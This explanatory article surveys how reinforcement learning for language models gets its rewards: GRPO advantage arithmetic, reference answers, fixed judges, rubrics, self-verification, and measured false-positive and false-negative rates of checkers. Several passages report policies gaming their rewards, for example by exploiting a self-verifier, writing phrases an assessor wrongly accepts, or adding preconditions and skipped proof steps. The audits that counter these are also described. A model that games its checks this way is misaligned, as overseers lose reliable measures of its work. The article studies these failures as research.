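# What supervision reinforcement learning methods for language models assume: reference answers, fixed judges, rubrics and self-verification

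## What does reinforcement learning need before it can score an answer?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It first learns to do this by predicting the next token across a very large body of writing. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model being trained, called the policy, answers prompts. A procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with higher rewards more likely. The policy learns about good and bad answers at this stage only through the reward, so the people who set up the training have to decide where the reward comes from.

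A training method can score the answer to an arithmetic problem by comparing it with a stored correct result. An essay has no such result, so the method might use a second language model as a judge, check the essay against a written list of requirements, or have the model being trained grade its own work. The way training uses the reward determines what each of these must provide.

### From reward to update

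In each round of training, the software samples several answers to a prompt from the policy, with enough randomness that the answers differ. Each answer gets a reward. The algorithm then makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable, and the next round starts from the slightly changed policy. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, point out that sampling a prompt repeatedly measures the policy's current uncertainty on it and supplies right and wrong attempts to compare. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes a run that sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 training steps.

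The algorithm also needs a measure of how much to raise or lower the probability of each answer. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still describes as a prevailing approach. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as an alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. For $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, answer $i$ gets the "advantage"

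$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose the policy answers a problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times; they average 0.1875, and the square root of that is about 0.433. The right answer therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software averages the squares over $G-1$ instead of $G$, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.)

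The update then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(w_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A positive advantage encourages the policy to increase $w_i$, and a negative one encourages it to decrease $w_i$. Clipping removes the incentive to move $w_i$ much further than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in one step, and the last term, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. When the reward covers only the finished answer, every token in that answer gets the same advantage, so a long solution that ends in the right number gets +1.73 even for any mistaken steps.

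An answer's advantage depends on the rewards of the other answers in its group. A right answer gets +1.73 when it is the only right one of four, +1 when two are right and +0.58 when three are. The size of the gap between rewards cancels out, so rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 also produce advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. This is harmless with a right-or-wrong check, but when a judge's scores vary randomly in the second decimal, that noise produces advantages as large as a real difference in quality would. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation and would give the first answer an advantage of only 0.0075.

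### When every answer gets the same score

If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and the spread is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard practice and sets the advantage to zero in that case. *BV-Blend* (2026) uses the version with a small constant added to the denominator, which gives zero directly. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, and only the KL penalty is left. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this by running GRPO on 190 problems, on each of which all 512 answers sampled from a small mathematics model were right or all were wrong. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

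Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers is unanimous is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight answers, that is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and got 44% for groups of eight. They also prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update on one prompt is exactly the contrast between the right and wrong answers multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ is the number of right answers. This factor is zero for a unanimous group, 0.43 when one answer in four is right, and highest, at 0.5, when half are right.

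*DAPO* (2025) deals with this by discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and sampling more prompts until the batch contains only groups with both. It also reports that the number of prompts with all answers right kept rising during training. So even a perfectly reliable check can stop providing a training signal once the policy consistently answers the prompts correctly.

The same problem takes a subtler form when the reward is a graded score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models, which are trained to score answers. People usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. But a model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly identical scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The paper proves that the policy then takes a long time to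 improve by a fixed amount. The lower bound on that time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes the bound ten times larger. The theorem covers plain reward maximization, without GRPO's division, though the paper reports that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. It also shows that the same reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all, so a source of reward can't be certified independently of the policy it is meant to train.

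Scores must differ between answers, but they must also depend on which answers are correct. Giving a 1 to one of the four answers at random would produce the same +1.73 and −0.58 as an accurate check, because the formula uses only the scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the scoring procedure accepts.

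### Target, criteria and assessor

People use "supervision" to mean whatever gives the right answers the highest scores, and the word covers three separate things. A target is a reference answer that is known or assumed to be correct. A set of criteria, also called a rubric or checklist, lists what a good answer must do. An assessor scores the answer, using any target or criteria available. The assessor can be a checker (an ordinary program), a fixed judge (a language model that the policy's training leaves unchanged) or the policy itself. Scoring always requires an assessor, but the target and criteria are optional.

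For the prompt "What is 48 + 27?", the reference answer is 75. A program can extract the last number from the model's answer and compare it with 75, which is how *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a published recipe for training open models, scored grade-school word problems. A fixed judge could make the comparison instead, and would probably handle "seventy-five", which a simple program would not. Without the reference answer, the fixed judge has to do the addition itself, and the reward is only as good as its arithmetic. If the model being trained judges its own answers, it has to decide whether the 65 it has just written is right. Rubric criteria add little here, because "gives the correct total" only restates the reference answer, while "shows the working" adds a requirement that can't be checked by comparing the answer with 75.

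For the prompt "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word *travel*", a reference answer would be of little use, because a checker that compared other answers with it would reject nearly every good one. But the criteria can be read from the prompt. The answer must have exactly three bullet points, be about Paris and leave out the word *travel*. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example. An LLM judge marks each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria met, so an answer that meets two of the three gets 2/3.

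Code can check some of the criteria, but others need a judge. A few lines of code can count bullet points or search for a forbidden word, and Lambert and colleagues wrote one checking function for each type of constraint like these. Code can also confirm that the word "Paris" appears. But the trainer needs a judge to decide whether the bullet points are about the city, because three bullet points about Paris Hilton would also pass the word search.

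How the verdicts are combined changes what the policy learns from a group of answers. Suppose one answer meets all three criteria, a second has four bullet points, a third uses *travel*, and a fourth makes both mistakes. If a judge gives each answer a single, correct verdict, the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages are again +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The checklist scores them 1, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, which gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41. The difference matters more when no answer is fully correct, because single verdicts then give four zeros and no update. Checklist scores of 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 give advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1, so the policy does get an update, but it is towards answers that still break the instruction.

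Either a fixed judge or the policy itself can answer the same three yes-or-no questions. Dash and colleagues observe that with a fixed judge, the policy can raise its reward only by writing answers that the judge already scores highly. When the policy judges itself, training can also raise the reward by making the policy a more lenient judge, and they found that this happens unless something counteracts it.

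Real training runs often combine these parts. In DeepSeek's report, the reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The accuracy reward used a checker and either a target or a set of tests. The format reward used a checker and a criterion (put the reasoning between the designated tags), but no target. GRPO works the same way in all these cases. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) likewise conclude in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the main families of methods differ mostly in what the reward means and much less in the algorithm's structure.

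### Two ways to get a score wrong

Any assessor makes mistakes, and there are two kinds. Gupta and Joshi write $r^*$ for the reward the designer intends and $\tilde r$ for the reward the assessor outputs. A false positive is a wrong answer that gets rewarded, as when a judge accepts 65 as the sum of 48 and 27 because the explanation around it sounds competent. The false positive rate is $\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0)$. A false negative is a right answer that gets rejected, as when a checker that compares strings rejects "0.5" because the stored answer is "1/2". The false negative rate is $\rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$.

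What counts as a scoring error depends on what the designer wanted. Rewarding a solution that reaches the correct answer of 75 through two mistakes that cancel out is appropriate if the aim is a correct final number, but it is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning.

In the group with one right answer out of four, a false negative on that answer makes all four rewards 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group. If two answers are right and the checker rejects one of them, the rejected answer gets −0.58, and the policy moves away from a correct answer. When only one answer is right and the checker accepts a wrong answer as well, each of the two gets +1. If the checker rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one, the wrong answer gets +1.73 and the policy moves away from the right one.

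If an assessor's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, they partly average out over many groups. Subtracting the group mean then removes the constant part of the error and leaves the intended signal multiplied by $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, $J$ is 0.7, so the policy still learns in the right direction, at 70% of the strength. GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a further factor. Often, though, the errors also depend on other features of the answer. For example, if an assessor reliably accepts wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, the policy can learn to write that phrase.

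### From preference models to open-ended tasks

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach, developers collect people's rankings of paired answers, train a reward model on them, and then train the policy to raise the reward model's score. In November 2024 Lambert and colleagues kept this objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function, and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They credited earlier work that had done the same for mathematics alone. Their gains were modest. On a set of grade-school problems, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. They trained with PPO, while *DeepSeekMath* had used GRPO with a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with checkable rewards in January 2025 and made RLVR prominent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained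 with only rule-based rewards, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

According to the same report, this training left the model limited in areas such as writing and open-domain question answering, and DeepSeek went back to learned reward models for general requests. Researchers have since tried to extend the success of RLVR to tasks without an exact check. *Writing-Zero* (2025) was an early attempt, and Dash and colleagues worked on instructions that an answer can partly fulfil. Gupta and Joshi review other methods, some of which take the reward from a majority vote among the policy's own answers and so need no answer key. Others use the probability the policy assigns to a reference answer, which requires the key but no checker.

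## Which methods assume what?

Dash and colleagues compare thirteen published methods, including their own Soft-SVeRL, by the supervision each one assumes. Their table groups the methods into nine rows:

- Answer-likelihood RL is a group of four methods that need a reference answer but no checker, for example because they reward the policy for giving that answer a high probability.
- TTRL treats the most common answer among the policy's own samples as correct.
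- Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, present Intuitor, which rewards the policy for being confident in what it writes. Genius, in the same row, also learns from unlabelled prompts.
- *Writing-Zero* scores open-ended writing with a learned judge.
- URPO trains a single model both to write answers and to evaluate them.
- Compute as Teacher spends extra computation to generate supervision where no reference answer exists.
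- Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have one language model write a rubric for each prompt and another score answers against it.
- Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, train a judge that reasons before it gives a score, and then use its scores to train the policy. They call this method RLLM.
- Soft-SVeRL has the policy mark its own answers against a checklist.

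| Method | Gold answer | Fixed judge or reward model | Open-ended | Rubric | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-likelihood RL | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| TTRL | No | No | No | No | No |
| Intuitor / Genius | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| *Writing-Zero* | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| URPO | Mixed | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compute as Teacher | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
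| Reasoning over mathematical objects | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Soft-SVeRL | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The caption defines two of the five columns. "Gold answer" means that the method relies on a known final answer or reference outcome, not just preference data or labels for single criteria. "Fixed judge" covers both an outside judge and a separately trained reward model. Dash and colleagues don't define the other three columns there. Of these, "open-ended" most needs a definition, because eight of the nine rows have a Yes for it and the evidence for those entries varies widely in strength.

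### Gold answers and fixed judges

By the caption's definition, Soft-SVeRL needs no gold answers, but it does need another kind of gold label. Part of its training teaches the policy to judge, using examples with a prompt, an answer, one criterion and the correct verdict. For the prompt about Paris, such an example could contain an answer with four bullet points, the question "Does the response contain exactly three bullet points?" and the verdict "no". These labels give the policy a standard that doesn't depend on what it already tends to write. Dash and colleagues list the need for them as a limitation.

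The No under "fixed judge" is also correct but incomplete. No outside model scores the answers during training, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists beforehand, and its contribution was large. The evidence comes from runs with a separate judge, GPT-OSS-20B. On IFEval, which tests instructions that code can check, the policy rose from 73.89% to 82.41% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, but only to 75.07% with checklists it had written before training.

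Dash and colleagues call the version with a separate judge Soft-RLVR. It reached 85.00% on IFEval after 500 training steps, while Soft-SVeRL reached at most 77.02% after 100. The table has no row for Soft-RLVR, but its entries would be No, Yes, Yes, Yes, No, the same as those for Compute as Teacher.

Rubrics as Rewards has a Yes for gold answers because the model that writes the rubric sees them. The judge that scores the policy's answers does not. In one example from Gunjal and colleagues, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer uses a formula to calculate a full correction of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of dissolved ions) and recommends starting with about 150. The rubric requires the policy's answer to apply the same formula and recommend about 150 mEq. Because the rubric includes the recommended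 dose, the judge can check it without seeing the reference answer.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer. They tested the resulting policies on 1,000 prompts held out from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with these rubrics scored 32.0%, compared with 35.9% when the rubric writer saw reference answers. A policy trained on a judge's overall marks, with no rubric, scored 23.9%. Reference answers therefore improve the rubrics, but the method can work without them, so a single "Yes" for whether it assumes reference answers is incomplete.

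The row for RLLM has a Yes for a fixed judge because Aggarwal and colleagues finish training the judge before the policy starts training on its scores. They sample 16 answers to each prompt from the initial policy and have a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, label each answer as correct or incorrect. A 32-billion-parameter judge then learns to reproduce these labels on a balanced set of 18,774 examples. They describe the judge as trained "on-policy", which refers to the source of the answers it learns from and doesn't mean that it keeps learning while the policy trains.

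The Yes for gold answers is harder to defend, because in what Aggarwal and colleagues call their main setting, the policy trains on 3,000 mathematics problems without reference answers. Its average score on five competition benchmarks rose from 35.20% to 43.41%. When they gave reference answers to a judge trained to use them, the policy reached 43.24%, so the answers brought no visible benefit. The Yes may refer to another recipe in the same paper, in which a judge compares the policy's answers with known ones on a collection of 248,000 generated problems, but one row can't describe both recipes.

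Aggarwal and colleagues also ran a test in which the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, served as both policy and judge, and the average rose to 38.84%. Their objective adjusts only the policy's weights, so the judge stays as it was at the start. The No under "self-verification" is therefore reasonable if the term means that the policy and the judge share the weights being trained.

### What counts as open-ended?

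A Yes in the open-ended column could mean that a method can run on open-ended prompts, that researchers trained a policy on such prompts, or that a policy trained on something else got better at them. Intuitor, for example, can run on any prompt because it needs only the probabilities the policy gives to each token, but Zhao and colleagues used it to train policies on mathematics problems and, in a second version, on programming problems.

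On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4.1 judges answers to general requests, training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with Intuitor raised its win rate from 3.72% to 7.10%. Ordinary GRPO with gold answers raised it to 6.91%, and a version that rewarded the policy's most common answer, following TTRL, raised it to 6.17%. Training on mathematics therefore helped with general requests under all three rewards, which is evidence of transfer. It doesn't show that confidence, the reward Intuitor uses, would be a good reward for training on open-ended prompts.

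If transfer is enough for a Yes, TTRL should have one too. Dash and colleagues give it a No because its reward depends on a majority vote over answers that a program can extract, and because they see no evidence that this works for open-ended evaluation. That standard is sensible, but under it Intuitor's Yes rests on what the method could do in principle.

There is less evidence on Genius. Zhao and colleagues describe it, TTRL and two other methods as "often restricted to specific task distributions". Because this remark covers four methods at once, it is weak evidence against the "Yes" that Genius shares with Intuitor.

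The Yes for Soft-SVeRL also needs a qualification. Dash and colleagues trained and tested it on prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as length limits and required keywords, all of which code can check. These prompts are open-ended in the sense that they have many acceptable answers, but the results don't show how the method would do on an essay whose quality no program can measure. The paper leaves open-ended writing to future work.

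Other rows have better support. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical questions and scored their free-form answers. Aggarwal and colleagues trained one set of policies on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of user conversations with chatbots, and tested them on AlpacaEval and a similar benchmark.

Aggarwal and colleagues also divide tasks into three kinds, which is more useful than a plain Yes or No for "open-ended". A task is easy to verify if simple rules can confirm the final answer. It is hard to verify if it has a correct answer but recognizing that answer takes reasoning, as when two long formulas look different but mean the same thing. It is non-verifiable if quality is subjective. The constraints in Soft-SVeRL's evaluation are easy to verify, even though the training reward came from a model's verdicts.

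### What the five columns leave out

The caption's definitions also leave out some kinds of supervision. Dash and colleagues describe URPO as relying on preference data and verifiable reasoning tasks. The reasoning tasks presumably explain its "Mixed" entry under "gold answer", but the table has no column for preference data.

The methods also differ in who writes the criteria, whether training uses a model stronger than the policy, what labelled data trains the assessor, and whether each answer must contain a short result that a program can extract. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that voting methods need such a result because the software has to decide which answers agree. Agreement is easy to check for a number in a marked box and difficult to check for most general requests.

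The answers depend on the version of a method, so the table below gives different versions their own rows.

| Method and version | Who writes the criteria | Stronger outside model | Short answer to extract | Labelled data that trains the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | No criteria | No | Yes | None |
| Intuitor | No criteria | No | No | None |
| Rubrics as Rewards, with reference answers | GPT-4o or o3-mini, from the reference answer | Yes, for rubrics and judging | No | None |
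| Rubrics as Rewards, without reference answers | A language model, from the prompt | Yes, for judging; optional for rubrics | No | None |
| Rubrics as Rewards, with human rubrics | Physicians | Yes, for judging | No | None |
| RLLM, with a trained judge | No explicit criteria | Yes, for labels and judging | No | 18,774 examples with labels from GPT-OSS-120B |
| RLLM, same model as policy and judge | No explicit criteria | No | No | None |
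| Soft-RLVR | DeepSeek-R1, from the prompt | Yes, for checklists and judging | No | None |
| Soft-SVeRL | DeepSeek-R1, from the prompt | Yes, for checklists | No | Gold verdicts on single criteria, plus the policy's own confident verdicts |

"None" in the last column means that nobody trained the assessor for the task. The judges in Rubrics as Rewards and Soft-RLVR are ready-made models, and the table doesn't show the work that went into making them.

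TTRL, Intuitor and the version of RLLM with one model in both roles are the only methods in the table that use neither a stronger outside model nor labelled data. The evidence for them as training methods comes from tasks with definite answers, mostly mathematics. The versions trained on medical questions or general instructions all used a stronger model to write the rubric, label the judge's examples or do the judging, so they still relied on outside help without a reference answer.

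Soft-RLVR and Soft-SVeRL also differ in when they need an outside model. In Dash and colleagues' runs, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt and most checklists have five to eight items, so Soft-RLVR needs 40 to 64 verdicts from its outside judge each time it trains on a typical prompt. Soft-SVeRL removes the outside judge but, like Soft-RLVR, still needs a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to write each checklist once.

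Some entries list what the researchers used, which is more than the method requires. Gunjal and colleagues compared models that wrote rubrics without reference answers. The policy scored 34.2% on HealthBench when trained with GPT-4o's rubrics and 31.9% with rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model about the size of the policy. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, policies still did better when trained with rubrics than with overall marks. A stronger model helps as the rubric writer or the judge, but these results don't show that the method requires one.

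### Intrinsic or external?

He et al. divide methods by the source of the reward. They consider only training without ground-truth labels on verifiable tasks and exclude general "self-rewarding" methods, so most rows of the Soft-SVeRL table fall outside their scope. Intrinsic rewards come from the model's confidence, as in Intuitor, or from agreement among its answers, as in TTRL. External rewards come from unlabelled text or from tasks where checking a solution is easier than finding one. For example, RPT rewards correct next-token predictions in existing text, and a proof checker can confirm in seconds a proof that took years to find.

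He and colleagues base the division on how far each kind of reward can take training. They argue that an intrinsic reward can only draw on what the model already knows, whereas a compiler stays just as reliable as the policy improves. The Soft-SVeRL table doesn't show this difference because it has no column for checks by a program.

Self-verification doesn't fit neatly into the division between external and intrinsic rewards. He et al. count it as external because it relies on checking an answer being easier than finding one. They test it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Finding the expression can take a long search, but checking it takes only a little arithmetic. However, the policy does that arithmetic itself, so the reward also fits their description of an intrinsic reward, one "generated solely by the model itself".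 Training also affected the reward's accuracy, which fell around step 200 as training pushed the policy toward exploiting the verifier, and then recovered.

Zhao and colleagues would classify the same method the opposite way. Their category, reinforcement learning from internal feedback, covers training that uses the model's own assessment of its outputs instead of external evaluation. Soft-SVeRL and the Countdown experiment both fit that description, at least in their rewards.

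Zhao and colleagues classify by what gives the verdict, while He and colleagues classify by whether the task offers an easy way to check it. Both distinctions matter for self-verification. Countdown has a simple procedure that the policy can follow to check its work, but a request for a moving poem doesn't. In both cases, training changes the model that gives the verdict, so calling self-verification "external" is misleading if it suggests that the verdict is as reliable as a compiler's.

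Dash and colleagues propose another distinction, between "rubric-bound" settings, where the main difficulty is finding good criteria, and "verifier-bound" settings, where the criteria are available but the judge makes mistakes. They place their own work in the second group, but their results suggest that it belongs in both. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, replacing DeepSeek-R1's checklists with the untrained policy's lowered the IFEval score by 7.3 points. With DeepSeek-R1's checklists, using the untrained policy as the judge instead of GPT-OSS-20B lowered it by 8.6 points.

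Some papers treat one category as a special case of another. Gunjal and colleagues describe RLVR as a rubric with a single criterion, that the answer matches the known correct one. Aggarwal and colleagues describe rubric methods as a special case of RLLM, because a judge that reasons can apply suitable criteria without a written list. The first claim is true of the formula, since a weighted average of one verdict is that verdict. But a one-item rubric that replaces an answer key still requires someone to supply the correct answer, and anyone who drops the rubric has to rely on the judge to determine, in the acidosis example, that the first dose should be about 150 mEq and not 780.

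## When is a known answer enough?

A program can easily check the policy's reply when the right answer is a whole number, and training then needs little other supervision. When a right answer can take many forms, the program makes mistakes, and the harm to training depends more on the kind of mistakes than on their number.

### From a known answer to a reward

A checker for mathematics extracts the final answer from the reply, strips spaces and other formatting, and compares the result with the reference. Suppose the reference is 1/2 and the reply ends with 0.50 in the box that the prompt asked for. The checker rejects this answer if it compares only strings, but accepts it if it also compares numerical values. An answer of $x(x+1)$ where the reference is $x^2+x$ needs a third method, an algebra program that can tell when two expressions are equal. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*,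 tested four checker settings, one of which tries these three methods in order.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained on 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming tasks. Every answer received a reward of either 1 or 0. A program that passed only some of its tests got 0, because partial credit might have encouraged the model to memorize public test cases.

Programming tasks usually have more than one correct solution, so the checker runs the policy's program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker doesn't need a stored answer. It takes a formal statement and a proposed proof, and accepts the proof if every step follows. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) applies the same idea to false theorems. Each theorem has its own small program that tests whether a proposed counterexample disproves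 it, so the policy gets credit for any valid counterexample, not just a stored one. The median check took 132 milliseconds.

All of these need something in place before training starts. Matching needs a reference answer that is correct, short and easy for a program to compare with other answers. Aggarwal and colleagues compared rule-based checkers with language models that judge whether two answers are equivalent, and found that a strong model becomes very important when answers are harder to compare. The choice of checker matters less for plain numerical answers to competition problems, which make up much of DeepScaleR, a common training set. A test suite needs inputs that expose any wrong program the policy is likely to write. A proof checker needs a formal statement that captures the intended problem.

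### How often checkers are wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule checkers on questions from four mathematics collections. GPT-4o's verdicts served as the ground truth, and two people who labelled 1,000 of the examples agreed with them closely. On answers from a strong 32-billion-parameter model, the checkers had a precision of at least 0.99, meaning at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right. Their average recall, the share of right answers they accepted, ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, so they rejected between 7% and 14% of right answers. On general-science questions, their recall was only 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58.

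The rejected answers included 45° where the reference was π/4, and $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$ where the reference was the symbol for "$n$ choose 4". Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder questions that only those models can solve, whose answers are more difficult to match. A checker's recall can therefore fall as the policy improves, with no change to its code.

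Xin measured false negatives without anyone having to judge the answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and gave each checker the original and the rewrite, so any rejection was an error. The four checker settings accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. Two of the settings belong to the same library, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. In the library's default setting, 93.0% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation rather than difficult mathematics.

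The default setting accepted 79.9% of Xin's rewrites, while Huang and colleagues found an average recall of 0.93 for a checker from the same library. The figures are compatible because Xin didn't weight the rewrites by how often models write them. We can't use the audit to predict how many correct answers a checker will reject during training, but it shows how much the acceptance rate depends on a setting that papers almost never report.

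It also found that the checker that tries three methods gives false positives, because it accepts numbers within 0.01% of the reference. The checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, but accepted all of them when the reference was 10,000 or more. An answer of 10,001 in place of 10,000 would earn the full reward.

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call a figure of 38% from the same work a false negative rate, but a false negative rate is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. For example, if 700 of 1,000 answers are right and the checker rejects 100 of those along with all 300 wrong ones, 25% of the rejected answers are right, but the false negative rate is 14%.

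### When the test is incomplete

Test suites tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong programs. Suppose a function meant to recognize prime numbers is tested on 2, 7 and 10. A program that accepts 2 and every odd number passes all three tests, although it wrongly accepts 9. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that made the test suites of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times larger, which lowered models' pass rates by as much as 28.9%. They also cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

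Adding tests doesn't always help. In the same audit, tests that a language model wrote to repair the suites were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference patch. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a matching rule, a test suite or a judge.

Even a flawless proof checker can reward the wrong thing, because it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Any statement about all even primes above 2 is true, for example, because no such numbers exist. An audit of five collections of formal theorems, also in Gupta and Joshi's review, reports 4,833 findings. Some were empty statements like this one, which inflate scores, and others were statements that nobody could prove, which lower them.

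*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) deals with this by auditing every submission before scoring it. The policy writes a program and the material a proof checker needs to confirm that the program meets its specification. The audit allows added assertions inside the program, which are part of the proof work, but not added preconditions, because a program that only has to work on some inputs solves an easier problem. It also rejects submissions that instruct the proof checker to accept a step without proof, and scores them below submitting nothing. In the runs with a 35-billion-parameter model, audit failures fell to nearly zero on two tasks and to 0.4% of submissions on a third, so the policy largely stopped trying these routes once they were no longer rewarded.

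A language model wrote the checkers in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, which was another reason to audit them. One author judged 177 of the policies' proposed counterexamples by hand, including 101 that the checkers had accepted, and traced no error to a faulty checker. That is encouraging, but if about 3% of acceptances had been faulty, a random sample of 101 would still have had roughly a one-in-twenty chance of including none of them.

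### How errors shrink the learning signal

The factor $J$, which measures how much of the learning signal survives a checker's errors, follows from the two error rates. A wrong answer earns 1 with probability $\rho^+$, and a right answer earns 1 with probability $1-\rho^-$. With $r^*$ as the correct reward and $\tilde r$ as the one the checker gives, a single equation covers both cases:

$$E[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

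The factor in brackets is $J$. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers is right, the average reward is $\rho^+ + Jp$. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, and in a large group this leaves an expected value of

$$\rho^+ + J r^* - (\rho^+ + Jp) = J\,(r^*-p)$$

A perfect checker would give $r^*-p$. At $J=0$ the reward carries no information about correctness, and when $J<0$ training favors wrong answers.

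GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors also change. The checker accepts a share $q=\rho^+ + Jp$ of all answers, so in a large group the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers shrinks by a factor of

$$J\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

Gupta and Joshi give error rates from Cai and colleagues for two assessors on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table adds what these rates imply for problems the policy solves half the time and those it solves 5% of the time, assuming the rates are the same for both kinds of problem.

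| | Rule checker | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0% | 33.6% |
| False negatives | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| $J$ | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Signal after GRPO's division, half the answers right | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Signal after GRPO's division, 5% of answers right | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Share of rewarded answers that are wrong, 5% of answers right | 0% | 88% |

$J$ summarizes the judge's quality well on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard problems it makes the judge look better than it is, because wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones and a third of the wrong answers earn a reward. A programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, summarized by Gupta and Joshi, also suggests that false positives are worse than false negatives. With $J$ at 0.3 in both cases, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when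 there were no errors.

Cai and colleagues trained four models with each kind of reward, and all four averaged lower on six mathematics benchmarks with a judge than with a rule checker. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, reached 29.6% with the judge and 41.1% with the rules. This fits the order of the two $J$ values. But Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% with the judge, although a positive $J$ predicts that a model will still improve, only more slowly.

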